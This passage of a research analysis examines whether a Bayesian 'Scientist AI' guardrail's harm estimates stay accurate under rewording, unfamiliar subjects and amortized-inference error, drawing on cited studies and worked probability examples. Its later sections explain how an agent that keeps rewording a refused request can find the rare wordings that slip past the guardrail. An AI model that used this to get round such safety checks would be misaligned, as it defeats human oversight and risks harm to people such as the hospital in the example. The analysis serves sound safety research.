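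Even the average shifts could move a harm estimate across a guardrail's threshold of 0.01. The standard refusal had an average score of 0.999, which would correspond to a harm estimate of 0.001, while "I am sorry, I cannot assist with that." averaged 0.981, which would correspond to 0.019. But these scores are not reliable as probabilities of harm. On a separate test with human safety labels, this model's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 26 percentage points on average.

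*The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports 20 runs of Llama 3.1 8B on each of 876 harmful prompts, with different random seeds and temperatures (a setting that controls how random the output is). The wording never changed, but 32 per cent of the prompts got different decisions in at least two runs. When output involves random sampling, studies of rewording therefore need to measure how much decisions vary with the wording unchanged. This baseline matters, for example, for the contradictory refusals that Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) found among paraphrases of harmless prompts in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* They also found that a model's overall rate of false refusals can hide how consistent its decisions are.

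The best evidence against a large wording effect comes from *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026), which uses the models' own noise as a baseline. It compares the verdicts of several guard models under six kinds of English rewording and finds no change beyond that noise. The proportion of harmful cases that the guards caught fell only for gpt-oss-120b under terse wording, by 1.3 percentage points.

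False-alarm rates did shift somewhat with wording. Polite, wordy phrasing lowered the rate by 4.8 points for Nemotron 3 Nano 4B but raised it by 3.0 points for Qwen 3.5 9B. These opposite shifts under the same style suggest that they come from the individual models and not from a real difference in risk.

This result deserves more weight than the table of flip rates, because the guards are newer and the comparison accounts for noise. But it still concerns verdicts, and a harm estimate can shift without changing the verdict.

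Harm estimates could depend on the wording of the harm definition as well as the wording of the action. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tests something similar by giving the models Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 the same posts with more or less detailed moderation policies. The decision stayed the same for 95 per cent of random posts with Gemma and 96 per cent with Qwen. More detail can legitimately change a decision, so the remaining 4 or 5 per cent aren't all errors. But most random posts are probably harmless, and it is easy to be consistent about obvious cases.

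### Larger models and longer reasoning

Many of the models with less favourable results were small or old, so the problem may shrink as models improve. Faghih and colleagues' tests of six sizes of the Qwen 3 model, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, partly support this. The table shows the percentage of original questions that each size answered correctly, and the percentage of questions on which its verdicts were mixed across wordings. TruthfulQA is a test built around common misconceptions.

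| Model | GSM8K correct | GSM8K mixed | TruthfulQA correct | TruthfulQA mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 0.6B | 62.7 | 47.6 | 20.4 | 41.1 |
| Qwen 3, 1.7B | 83.1 | 31.7 | 16.9 | 39.2 |
| Qwen 3, 4B | 90.8 | 23.1 | 35.7 | 47.4 |
| Qwen 3, 8B | 93.2 | 20.8 | 47.4 | 31.4 |
| Qwen 3, 14B | 94.6 | 17.2 | 62.6 | 26.0 |
| Qwen 3, 32B | 94.2 | 16.5 | 65.2 | 25.8 |

Larger models are clearly more consistent, but going from 14 to 32 billion parameters barely improved consistency. The largest model answered 94 per cent of the school mathematics questions correctly in their original wording, but still had mixed verdicts on one question in six.

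A model can also be perfectly consistent but useless if it always picks the same option, whatever the question. Lunardi and colleagues found four weak models that may have done this, since their accuracies were identical on all six tests. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was −0.51 among models with up to 15 billion parameters and +0.79 among larger models.

The evidence on whether reasoning makes models more consistent is mixed. Long written reasoning made the Qwen 3 models more accurate and more consistent on average, although considerable instability remained. When Lunardi and colleagues had models write out five lines of reasoning per question and took a majority vote, consistency fell by about 7 per cent, and accuracy typically rose by less than 3 per cent. The difference may be due to the models, since many of those that Lunardi and colleagues tested made up reasoning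 steps, and a made-up step gives the wording another way to affect the answer. A Scientist AI's Explainer would need to avoid making up steps in this way.

More recent models can still react to wording when the prompt states all the relevant probabilities. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tests this with high-stakes decisions described in terms of gains or losses, such as "a 20 per cent chance of recovery" and "an 80 per cent chance of no recovery". The recommendation changed category in 63 per cent of cases for the older GPT-4o mini, 33 per cent for GPT-5 and 23 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models aren't always steadier, since the rate for GPT-4.1 mini, which is smaller and older than GPT-5, was 29 per cent.

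The models also rated the risk higher when the description mentioned losses. This increase was about five times as large when the chance of a good outcome was 20 per cent as when it was 80 per cent. In a further test of three models, the change in wording altered the recommendation about as often with conversational prompts (34 per cent of cases) as with the original fixed templates (37 per cent).

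A Predictor would estimate probabilities and leave recommendations to others, so it would avoid part of this problem. Models stronger than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have also since appeared. Still, the result counts against the idea that having the right numbers makes a model insensitive to wording, because the prompt included those numbers.

### Familiar wording as a cause

When a question has one correct answer and a model's answer changes with the wording, at least one of its answers is wrong. The change doesn't show whether the shared network, poor training data or an ambiguous question caused the error. Only an error caused by the shared network would clearly be an amortization error.

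Faghih and colleagues suggest that different wordings activate different associations inside the network, so it retrieves a fact under one wording and misses it under another. They didn't test this directly, but they note that models often fail on the original wording of a question and succeed on a paraphrase. Memorization of test questions can't explain this, since it should favour the original wording.

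Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, came closer to isolating a cause by training their own models. They trained one model on a large collection of English documents and another on the same documents machine-translated into Spanish and back, which changed the wording but kept most of the content. They also trained English and Spanish models of several sizes on matching text. Standard multiple-choice scoring, which picks the answer whose words have the highest probability, showed gaps of more than two points between models trained on the same material. When the researchers scored each option by its most probable paraphrase, the gaps shrank to less than one point.

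The wording of the training text can thus affect a model's score even when the facts in it stay the same. But the scores are based on string probabilities, which should differ between synonyms anyway. When the smallest English and Spanish models wrote out their answers to a set of science questions, they got 33.1 and 33.2 per cent right, although their standard scores were about five points apart. The experiment is therefore most relevant to a guardrail that takes its harm estimate from the probability of particular words, and gives less reason to expect errors in a Predictor trained on the truth of statements.

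Harm classifiers seem to have more trouble with unusual wording. Pinneri and Louizos had responses rewritten in the style of Shakespeare, legal documents, melodrama and pirates. Among responses that a classifier had confidently rated safe, fewer than 1 per cent had at least one version labelled unsafe after ordinary paraphrasing, compared with between 6 and 49 per cent after the stylised rewriting, depending on the classifier. Some of the rewritten versions also changed the meaning, and label changes did not consistently increase for responses first rated unsafe. But the increase for safe responses appeared in all six classifiers, so a harmless statement was more likely to be wrongly labelled unsafe in an odd style than in plain English.

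## Queries unlike the training data

A query can differ from the training data in its words, its subject or both. Researchers call this distribution shift. Comparing paraphrases can expose an error caused by unfamiliar words, but it can easily miss one caused by an unfamiliar subject.

Suppose the supplier of the hospital's power controller starts calling it a "PDX node". The records include the supplier's notice of the new name, so the exact posterior gives the update a harm probability of 0.028 under either name. A Predictor trained on few examples of the new name might still give 0.028 for the old name but 0.004 for the new one. Because the two queries are equivalent, comparing the answers would show that at least one is wrong.

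Suppose the hospital replaces its diesel generators with fuel cells, which hardly appear in the records. The exact posterior might give the same update a harm probability of 0.05, partly because the records contain so little about how the controller and the fuel cells work together. If the Predictor treats fuel cells like diesel generators, it might give 0.003 under every wording, so its estimates would be consistent but too low.

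New equipment usually brings new vocabulary, so errors from unfamiliar subjects and unfamiliar words can occur together. The Shakespeare and pirate rewritings tested unfamiliar words. For unfamiliar subjects, the clearest evidence comes from numerical problems in which a slow method can compute the correct posterior.

### Amortized inference outside its training range

Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*, began with a problem whose posterior can be calculated exactly. Ten hidden numbers each have a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and each observed value is a hidden number plus noise of variance 1. Given an observed value $x$, the hidden number's posterior has mean $x/2$ and variance $1/2$. The researchers trained a network on 1,024 simulated cases, with observed values centred on 0, then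 tested it on observations further and further from 0.

The network failed completely once all ten observed values were around 2. The correct posterior there has a mean of about 1 and the same variance of $1/2$ as everywhere else. The network's variance instead fell to almost zero, its lowest value, which indicated high confidence in a badly wrong estimate.

Values of 2 aren't extreme in this problem. Each observed value has a standard deviation of about 1.41 in training, and about 3 per cent of simulated cases lie at least as far from the centre as a case whose ten values are all 2. Roughly 30 of the 1,024 training cases were that far out, though almost all in other directions. The failure began at inputs that were uncommon but far from impossible under the model.

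Mishra and colleagues also retrained the network with an extra loss that penalizes violations of Bayes' rule on 32 unlabelled observations. Its posteriors were then almost perfect, even at values far from all the training data. So the network could represent accurate posteriors, but ordinary training had not produced them.

The same thing happened with data not chosen to be unusual. Mishra and colleagues modelled yearly changes in air passenger numbers from 15 European countries to the United States between 2004 and 2019, using the previous year's change, household debt and national income. For many of the countries, the network's posterior was highly inaccurate compared with that of Stan, a widely used program for MCMC. This network had also trained on only 1,024 simulations, which is very few. But a network trained on 32,768 simulations from a model of nerve cells also failed when the test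 parameters were centred two prior standard deviations below the training ones. Its posterior predicted voltage curves that didn't match the observed ones.

Ko and Domke (2026), in *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference*, trained a network far more heavily, for 100,000 steps on freshly simulated problems. The network takes a description of the statistical model as input along with the data, so it can be used for many different models. This makes it somewhat closer to a Predictor, which must also infer the kind of problem from its input. The training problems had at most 16 hidden numbers and 256 observations.

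Ko and Domke checked how often the network's 90 per cent intervals contained the true value. They did so 87.5 per cent of the time within the training range, and 91 per cent of the time with up to 400 observations, which is modestly outside that range. With up to 1,024 observations, the figure fell to 57 per cent.

To see what this could mean for a refusal threshold, suppose the errors follow a bell curve and the intervals' only fault is that they are too narrow. Coverage of 57 per cent then implies that the real spread is about 2.1 times the stated one. The network's 1 per cent tail would start only 1.12 real standard deviations from the centre, so outcomes in it would occur about 13 per cent of the time. The same calculation gives 1.5 per cent with the coverage found inside the training range.

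In a separate test with up to 32 hidden numbers and 512 observations, Ko and Domke compared the network's posteriors with very long runs of NUTS, a standard form of MCMC. The table shows the distance from these long runs, or roughly how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The third column is for the network's samples after reweighting with the exact prior and likelihood, and the last is for shorter NUTS runs.

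| What exceeded the training range | Network alone | Network, reweighted | Shorter NUTS runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| hidden numbers | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.012 |
| observations | 0.027 | 0.0013 | 0.0025 |
| both | 0.040 | 0.0039 | 0.0052 |

The network took at most a tenth of a second per problem, and NUTS took between one and a half and five minutes. When only the number of observations grew, the network's distance was about eleven times that of NUTS, but reweighting removed nearly all of it. When only the number of hidden numbers grew, reweighting helped much less and made the estimated covariances worse. The damage thus depended on what was new about the problem as well as on how far it lay outside the range. (The network's average distance on problems inside the range was 0.041, but those were different problems, some with only one observation, so the figures don't show how much the shift itself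 added.)

Ko and Domke's network cannot accept a type of likelihood that was absent from its training. To add one, Ko and Domke had to train a new input module, which took about five hours on a graphics processor. A Predictor that reads English can accept unfamiliar queries, so it would return a number for the fuel cells whether or not its training had prepared it for them.

*BayesFlow 2* (2026) explains that a converged MCMC sampler returns the posterior of the assumed model even if that model describes reality badly. An amortized network can deviate from that posterior, and its output may then not correspond to any coherent Bayesian update. *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* divides the network's error at an input into two parts. The paper derives a bound for the first part, which depends on the distribution of the training data. The bound does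 not cover the second part, extrapolation error, which arises when the input lies outside anything the simulator can produce.

Many of these studies deal with a simulator that is wrong about the world. That problem should not arise for a Scientist AI, because Bengio and colleagues assume that at least one of their theories is correct. But a wrong simulator only partly explains the failures. According to *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (2024), a perfectly converged network would match the exact posterior even if the simulator were wrong. Finite training prevents this because unusual cases are too rare to have much influence on the loss.

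Amortized inference may be especially fragile when it weighs rival theories. *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency* (Kucharský, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to amortize the choice between statistical models in two synthetic and two real case studies. Methods that first estimated each model's parameters consistently outperformed networks that output the models' probabilities directly. A Predictor's fast answer is more like the direct method, since it must reflect the weights of all the theories without calculating those weights.

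### What a GFlowNet has never reached

A GFlowNet has a related problem with objects that it never builds during training. *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (2025) illustrates this with a chain of 100 states. The sampler starts at the first state and, at each one, either stops or moves to the next. The first and last states each have a score of 101 and the 98 between them each have 1, so the scores add up to 300. A correct sampler would end at the last state about 34 per cent of the time ($101/300$).

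If an untrained sampler stops with probability one half at each state, it reaches the last state with probability $0.5^{99}$, or about $1.6 \times 10^{-30}$. Until it gets there, it can fit the other 99 states perfectly by learning a total of $Z = 199$. The trajectory balance loss is then zero on every trajectory the sampler generates, even though the last state should receive a third of the probability.

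Theoretical results also suggest that accuracy depends on how well training covers the possible objects. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (2026) proves that a low balance loss limits the sampling error, measured by the KL divergence in both directions, but the limit is weak if coverage is poor. *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior* (2025) finds that the number of training samples needed depends critically on how well they cover the trajectories that a correct sampler would often take.

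A sampler that reads the query has a harder task because each query can change the scores. A theory about fuel cells might have a low score for every query in training and a high one for the hospital's next update. Whether the sampler then finds that theory depends on how well it generalizes, which none of these results measures.

### What the accuracy claim assumes

Bengio and colleagues argue that their 2026 design turns the problem of generalizing from training to use into a problem of optimization. The exact posterior $P_n$ is defined for every query and doesn't change when users ask about new things, so the Predictor needs more computation to approach it, not more data. Developers can train on any query they think to include, which is an advantage over a system that can learn only from labelled examples. They still have to find a network that is accurate on queries they didn't include.

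The paper's Assumption 4.13 covers this step. Let $\lambda_n$ be the probability distribution of the queries that the Predictor will meet in use, and let $Q_t$ be the Predictor after an amount of training $t$. The assumption is that there are error limits $\delta_t$ which shrink to zero as training continues, such that

$$\lambda_n\bigl(\{(x,y) : |Q_t(y \mid x) - P_n(y \mid x)| > \delta_t\}\bigr) \to 0.$$

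With enough training, both the permitted error and the share of queries that exceed it become as small as one likes. This is called convergence in probability. It allows large errors on some queries at every stage of training, as long as those queries become rarer in use.

From this, Bengio and colleagues derive a property they call epistemic caution. For a chosen level $\rho$, the Predictor fails on a query if it gives a probability below $\rho/2$ when the posterior gives one above $\rho$. The mirror-image error near a probability of 1 also counts as a failure. For example, with $\rho = 0.02$, an estimate of 0.00999 is a failure if the posterior probability is 0.028. A Predictor is epistemically cautious if, for every $\rho$ between 0 and 1, its failure rate in use shrinks to zero as training continues.

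Every failure involves an error larger than $\rho/2$. Once $\delta_t$ falls below $\rho/2$, every failure is therefore a query with an error above $\delta_t$. The share of such queries shrinks to zero by assumption, so the share of failures does too.

The definition also leaves out some errors that matter to a guardrail. Near zero, an underestimate can count as a failure only if the correct probability is more than twice the estimate. If the correct probability is 0.015, an estimate of 0.008 never counts as a failure, whatever $\rho$ is, but it puts the action below a threshold of 0.01.

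The argument thus depends almost entirely on Assumption 4.13, which Bengio and colleagues do not derive. The assumption would follow if training drove the objective $J$ to zero, but they don't show that any practical training method would achieve this, and they give no rate at which $\delta_t$ or the share of failures would fall. In Remark 4.15 they compare the overconfidence that may remain on rare queries to a well-established scientific theory that fails when an experiment tests it under conditions nobody had tried, a comparison that fits the fuel cells.

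### When rare queries become common

The guarantee is about the share of failures under one distribution of queries. If the distribution changes, the share can change even though the Predictor stays the same. Let $F$ be the set of queries on which the Predictor fails, and suppose that no query in $F$ becomes more than $r$ times as frequent as before. Writing $\lambda$ and $\lambda'$ for the old and new distributions,

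$$\lambda'(F) = \sum_{q \in F} \lambda'(q) \le r \sum_{q \in F} \lambda(q) = r\,\lambda(F).$$

If one query in a million led to a failure before and $r$ is 10,000, the rate can rise to one in a hundred. A guardrail that handles a million queries a day would then go from about one failure a day to about 10,000. The other queries would still make up 99 per cent of the traffic, down from 99.9999 per cent, so most of it would look the same as before.

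A factor of 10,000 is plausible for a single phrase or device. A supplier's private term might occur in one query in a million across all users, but in one in a hundred at a hospital that has just signed a contract with that supplier. If a query had zero probability under the old distribution, no finite $r$ applies and the inequality sets no limit. An agent that chooses its own wording can also shift the distribution, possibly toward the failures.

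Bengio and colleagues give no bound that connects the training distribution of queries, $\pi$, to $\lambda_n$. Such a bound would be useful because if no query were more than $r$ times as frequent in use as in training, the average loss in use would be at most $r$ times the average loss in training. But nearly every detailed description of an action is a string that nobody has written before, so its frequency in training means little. The developers would have to compare the frequencies of whole kinds of query instead, and assume that the network treats all queries of one kind alike.

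### The replies, and which of them developers can test

Semantic anchoring is the most relevant reply for unfamiliar words, since manuals, fault reports and the supplier's notice could link "PDX node" to "power controller". Bengio and colleagues suggest paraphrase and translation tests, which developers can run on any trained Predictor, but good results on common words would be weak evidence that the Predictor correctly handles a name that appears in three records.

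Bengio and colleagues also appeal to the compositional structure of language, which lets people understand new sentences by combining familiar parts. A Predictor that has learned the meanings of "update", "disconnect" and "fuel cell" could similarly interpret "The update will disconnect the fuel cells". Interpreting the sentence isn't enough to estimate how likely the event is, so the design also requires every future event to share a causal mechanism with some past one. Predictions about new equipment can then use laws that the records already constrain. This should improve the exact posterior's predictions about fuel cells, but the network still has to compute what those laws imply.

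For this reply, they propose tests of entailment and contradiction, and tests in fields where the training data consist mostly of reported claims rather than established facts. The tests in those fields come closest to covering unfamiliar subjects. Entailment tests are more limited, because a Predictor that consistently mistakes fuel cells for diesel generators could pass them all.

Requirement 5.17 concerns the training weight of safety queries. The objective is an average of the losses on individual queries, weighted by $\pi$, and queries about harm must together receive at least a minimum share $\tau_s$ of the weight:

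$$J(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\pi}\bigl[J_{(x,y)}(Q)\bigr], \qquad \pi(\text{safety queries}) \ge \tau_s.$$

This prevents training from neglecting harm altogether, but the minimum applies to the total and not to each subject or wording. Suppose $\tau_s$ is 0.2 and fuel cells account for one in 100,000 of the safety queries. Their weight is then two in a million, and the requirement is still met. Developers choose $\pi$, so they can check the total weight and the weight of any subject they think to list, but hazards that nobody has thought of are harder to check.

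Bengio and colleagues add that isolated misunderstandings lack the coordination that serious harm requires. Errors about an unfamiliar subject could be coordinated, because a Predictor that is wrong about fuel cells will probably be wrong about them in every query where they matter. Developers could test for this by checking whether errors cluster by subject.

Assumption 4.13 is about a limit that no training run reaches, so developers can test only a finite version of it. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one query in a million fails, they would need to test about three million random queries from actual use without a single failure. They would also need to know the correct posterior for each query, and the result would hold only while the distribution of queries stayed the same.

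Finally, Bengio and colleagues recommend that the system abstain when its uncertainty is large. That works if the Predictor becomes less certain as queries become less like its training data. In Mishra and colleagues' first experiment the opposite happened, so a rule that abstained only when the network's variance was high would have accepted its worst answers.

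## How estimation error changes a refusal

In the examples so far, the guardrail blocked an action if its harm estimate reached a fixed threshold of 0.01. Under the rule that Bengio and colleagues define in 2026, the guardrail instead compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it, and refuses if release would raise the risk by too much. An error in one estimate can therefore matter less or much more than under a fixed threshold, depending on the other estimate.

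### Comparing two small probabilities

Suppose an engineer asks how likely the update is to cut the hospital's power, and the Predictor's answer is the number $q$. Before the engineer gets the answer, the software around the Predictor asks it for two harm probabilities. One assumes that the system releases $q$, and the other that it releases nothing. The rest of the context, $c$, stays the same. The guardrail then calculates

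$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, \text{release } q) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, \text{release nothing}), \qquad \operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

and withholds the answer if $\Delta$ is at least $\alpha$, a threshold that the designers choose. The fraction $p/(1-p)$ is the odds of harm, so $\Delta$ is the change in the log-odds. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the guardrail refuses if release multiplies the odds of harm by $e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$ or more.

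Suppose the exact probability of harm is 0.0010 with release and 0.0008 without it. The table shows what the guardrail does with these values and with three sets of wrong estimates.

| Estimates | Release | Withhold | $\Delta$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exact | 0.0010 | 0.0008 | +0.22 | refuse |
| errors of 0.0003 in opposite directions | 0.0007 | 0.0011 | −0.45 | release |
| both too high by 0.0003 | 0.0013 | 0.0011 | +0.17 | release |
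| both half the correct value | 0.0005 | 0.0004 | +0.22 | refuse |

In the second row, two errors of 0.03 percentage points turn a correct refusal into a release. In the third row, the guardrail wrongly releases the answer even though both estimates are too high, because adding the same amount to both brings their ratio closer to one.

The last row counts in the rule's favour because the decision doesn't change if an unusual wording halves both estimates. The two queries contain the same description of the situation, so some wording errors may well cancel in this way, though nobody has measured how often.

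Small errors matter when probabilities are small, because an error $e$ in a probability $p$ shifts the log-odds by roughly $e/(p(1-p))$. An error of 0.0003 shifts them by about 0.3 when $p$ is 0.001, but by only 0.0012 when $p$ is 0.5. Training may leave such errors in place, because they hardly affect the loss. Each of the two errors in the second row adds less than 0.0000001 to a squared-error loss on its query, and less than 0.0001 nats to the log loss.

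The accuracy assumption in the 2026 paper doesn't solve this, because it concerns the plain difference between $Q$ and $P_n$. Even a limit of 0.0003 on that difference allows the values in the second row. Bengio and colleagues also clip every probability to a range from $\varepsilon$ to $1-\varepsilon$ before taking log-odds, to avoid infinite values. Clipping reduces the sensitivity, but the guardrail then ignores risks below $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the exact probabilities in the first row both become 0.001, so $\Delta$ is zero and the system releases the answer.

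For large dangers, the rule is more robust than a fixed threshold. Applied to the update, it compares installing with leaving the old software alone, instead of release with withholding. If the harm probability is 0.028 with the update and 0.001 without it, $\Delta$ is 3.36. Under the wording that lowered the first estimate to 0.00999, $\Delta$ is still 2.31, and the guardrail blocks an update that it would have allowed with a threshold of 0.01. To get the update past this rule, an error would have to lower the estimate to about 0.0012, which means cutting the weight of the dangerous theory from 0.03 to about 0.00025.

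An error in the other estimate could have the same effect. If the Predictor put the risk of leaving the old software alone at 0.024 instead of 0.001, the update would pass even with its own risk correctly estimated at 0.028. The wording of a request can therefore matter both in how it describes the action and in how it describes the alternative. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding is the conservative option. They say that agents need a conservative default action to fall back on, and that cases where abstaining carries its own risk need a separate analysis. Postponing a hospital's security update may be such a case.

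### A margin for error

The proposed protection against estimation error is to refuse slightly before the estimate reaches the threshold. If the estimate is never off by more than $\delta$ and lies between $\ell + \delta$ and $h - \delta$, the exact probability must lie between $\ell$ and $h$. Claim 4.18 in the 2026 paper is based on this reasoning. For example, with a fixed threshold of 0.01 and $\delta = 0.003$, the guardrail would allow an action only if its estimate were below 0.007.

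Under the comparison rule, the guardrail can allow for the worst-case error in both estimates by adding $\delta$ to the risk of release and subtracting it from the risk of withholding. With $\delta = 0.0003$, the wrong estimates of 0.0007 for release and 0.0011 for withholding become 0.0010 and 0.0008, so the guardrail correctly refuses.

The same margin would make the system nearly useless. Suppose the engineer asks what colour the new login screen is. The answer has no effect on harm, and the Predictor correctly gives 0.0008 with or without release. The worst case is then 0.0011 with release and 0.0005 without, so $\Delta$ is 0.79 and the guardrail refuses to answer. Even with perfect estimates, this margin would make the system refuse every question whose answer has no effect on harm, unless the background risk of harm were above about 0.003.

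A margin in log-odds avoids this, but it requires very accurate estimates. If each of the two log-odds is off by at most 0.05, $\Delta$ is off by at most 0.1, and the guardrail can safely release an answer whose estimated $\Delta$ is below 0.1. An error of 0.05 in the log-odds changes a small probability by about 5 per cent, or by 0.00004 when the probability is 0.0008. If each of the log-odds can be off by 0.1, the margin has to be 0.2, which is equal to $\alpha$, and the guardrail again refuses harmless answers.

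A deeper problem is that the claim limits the error to $\delta$ only for most queries, while the guardrail needs a limit that holds for the query it is judging. Formally, the claim is that the error is at most $\delta$ with probability greater than $1 - \beta$, where $\beta$ shrinks as computation increases.

Suppose the Predictor is off by 0.0001 on 99 per cent of queries and by 0.02 on the other 1 per cent. A margin of 0.0001 satisfies the claim with $\beta$ just over 0.01, but it offsets almost none of the error on that 1 per cent. A margin of 0.02 covers every query, but it is twice the threshold of 0.01, so the guardrail would block everything. This pattern is plausible, because Hülskamp and colleagues found most of their network's divergence in a minority of inputs. The guardrail needs some way to recognize which queries have the large errors.

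Bengio and colleagues have two ideas that could help account for estimation error. One is to ask the Predictor about the posterior itself, with a query such as "The exact posterior probability of harm is below 0.01." This is a mathematical claim with a definite answer, since the prior and the data determine the posterior. The Predictor's probability for it would reflect uncertainty from limited computation. The other idea, which they list as future work, is a separate estimator of the error in the risk estimate, so that the refusal threshold could be stricter where errors are likely.

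Both would help if they failed on different queries from the harm estimate. But the Predictor would use the same network to answer the question about the posterior as it used for the harm estimate, and the two queries would share much of their wording. If the network misreads a phrase in one query, it will probably misread it in the other. A separate estimator might do better, though it would also have to generalize to unfamiliar wording.

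*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) treats a learned guardrail as an approximate boundary around the set of safe behaviour. If the boundary lies wholly inside that set, the guardrail preserves safety but refuses some safe behaviour, and if it extends outside, the guardrail may permit violations. Robotics has methods for determining which is the case, but according to the paper, nobody has yet applied them systematically to foundation models.

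### Many small increases

The threshold $\alpha$ applies to one release at a time, so even with an exact posterior, a series of acceptable releases can together raise the risk of harm by an unacceptable amount. Suppose ten successive answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.19, just under the threshold. If the increases add, the odds of harm grow by a factor of $e^{1.9} \approx 6.7$, and a risk of 0.0008 becomes about 0.0053 without any refusals.

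Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second threshold, $A_{\text{safe}}$, for the increase over a whole deployment. They assume that a guardrail using the exact posterior would stay below it, and acknowledge that this doesn't follow from the rule for single releases. They suggest dividing the allowed total among the releases as one remedy.

Dividing $A_{\text{safe}}$ among the expected releases makes estimation error matter more. If $A_{\text{safe}}$ is 0.2 and the system expects 100 releases, each may raise the log-odds by at most 0.002. A relative error of 0.2 per cent in either harm probability is then enough to reverse a decision. For a harm probability of 0.001, that is an absolute error of 0.000002.

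### When an agent can try many wordings

A guardrail that is very reliable on a single request can be unreliable against someone who keeps rewording the request. Suppose that it wrongly passes one in 1,000 wordings of a dangerous request, and that wordings pass or fail independently. The probability that at least one of $k$ wordings passes is then $1 - 0.999^k$.

| Wordings tried | Probability that at least one passes |
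|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 |
| 3,000 | 0.95 |

A developer who tested randomly chosen wordings would find that the guardrail refuses 99.9 per cent of them. To keep the risk of at least one wording getting through at 1 per cent over 1,000 tries, the guardrail could allow only about one wording in 100,000.

A program that rewords a refused request and resubmits it selects for estimation errors, even if its developer only meant to clear up misunderstandings. It favors only errors that let requests through, since it has no reason to reword a request that has already passed.

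The effect of selecting among wordings depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose the exact $\Delta$ for a request is 0.4, the threshold is 0.2, and the errors in $\Delta$ are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. A single wording passes if its error lowers the estimate by at least two standard deviations, which happens 2.3 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one wording passes is 21 per cent with ten wordings and 90 per cent with 100. If the exact $\Delta$ is 0.8, a wording needs an error of six standard deviations, and the chance that any of 1,000 wordings passes is only about one in a million.

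Errors of this kind would endanger only borderline decisions, but existing systems have shown larger ones. In Pinneri and Louizos's test of refusals, a few of the shifts in Llama Guard's score were nearly as large as possible. Someone who selects wordings for a low harm score will find exactly those few, and they can get a clearly dangerous request past the guardrail as well as a borderline one.

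Different wordings of one request aren't independent. In the extreme case, either all of them pass or none do, and trying 1,000 is no better than trying one. Real paraphrases presumably fall between independence and this extreme, with groups of similar phrasings that succeed or fail together. This makes a given number of tries less likely to include a success. But it also makes a success more useful to the agent, because a phrasing that works for one request will probably work for others like it.

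If the context $c$ includes earlier queries, a series of reworded requests can be evidence about the agent that sent them, and so raise the harm probability under the exact posterior. A guardrail that evaluates each request on its own cannot account for the number of attempts.

### A cautious bound that holds for every query

In 2024, Bengio and colleagues looked for a guarantee about the harm probability under the true theory, instead of the average over all theories. Their main result uses the set of plausible theories. Let $\kappa$ be the fraction that decides whether a theory counts as plausible (the 2024 paper calls it $\alpha$), and let $\eta$ be a small chance of failure that the designers accept. If $\tau^*$ is the true theory, with prior weight $P(\tau^*)$, and $\kappa$ is less than $\eta\,P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1 - \eta$,

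$$P_{\tau^*}(H \mid x) \;\le\; \max_{\tau\ \text{plausible}} P_\tau(H \mid x)$$

at every moment and for every context $x$.

The proof tracks the weight of the true theory as data arrive. Misleading data can lower that weight, but its inverse doesn't rise on average. By Ville's inequality, a standard result about such quantities, the probability that the inverse ever reaches $r$ times its starting value is at most $1/r$. Taking $r = 1/\eta$ shows that, with probability at least $1 - \eta$, the weight of the true theory always stays above $\eta\,P(\tau^*)$. The true theory is then always in the plausible set, so the highest harm probability in that set is at least as high as the true one.

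The bound holds "for every context", which matters when an agent chooses its own wording. The 2026 accuracy claim, by contrast, allows a small share of bad queries, and an agent might find them. The bound fails only if the data are so misleading that the true theory drops out. Otherwise, no description of an action can get a bound below its true harm probability, however many the agent tries.

But this guarantee holds only for the exact calculation, which gets harder as the true theory's prior weight shrinks. With a prior weight of 0.001 and $\eta = 0.05$, $\kappa$ has to be below 0.00005. Under the prior in the 2025 proposal, where each extra bit halves a theory's weight, a true theory of 300 bits would require $\kappa$ to be below about $2.5 \times 10^{-92}$. The plausible set could then include theories with almost no weight, and the sampler would have to find any that predicts harm. If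 the sampler missed the true theory, the guarantee would no longer hold, and the sampler's output would not reveal the error. If it missed the theory under only some wordings, the agent could again select those wordings.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound that needs no plausible set. The bound is the largest product of a theory's weight and its harm probability, divided by $\eta\,P(\tau^*)$. In the hospital example, the largest product is $0.03 \times 0.9 = 0.027$. Dividing by 0.00005 gives 540, which places no limit on a probability. The division also magnifies errors, so an error of 0.0001 in the product changes the bound by 2.

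The third result assumes independent observations from one fixed distribution. With enough data, the true theory gets and keeps the largest weight. From then on, the theory with the largest product of weight and harm probability gives a harm probability at least as high as the true one. The result doesn't specify how much data is enough, so it can't be used to check whether a guardrail has reached that point.

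### How the bounds performed in the simulation

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules in the simulation with ten actions and 1,024 theories. Each action had ten randomly chosen yes-or-no features. The true theory's string of digits determined which features earned a reward, and the actual reward varied around the sum of those rewards with a standard deviation of 1. The agent started with equal weights on all 1,024 theories. The explosion level was roughly the average reward expected from the best action. Each episode lasted at most 25 steps.

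Harm probabilities in this setup are very sensitive to small mistakes. If an action's average reward is 2 below the explosion level, its harm probability is about 0.023. A mistake about one of the action's features can move the estimated average to 1 below that level, which raises the estimated harm probability to 0.16.

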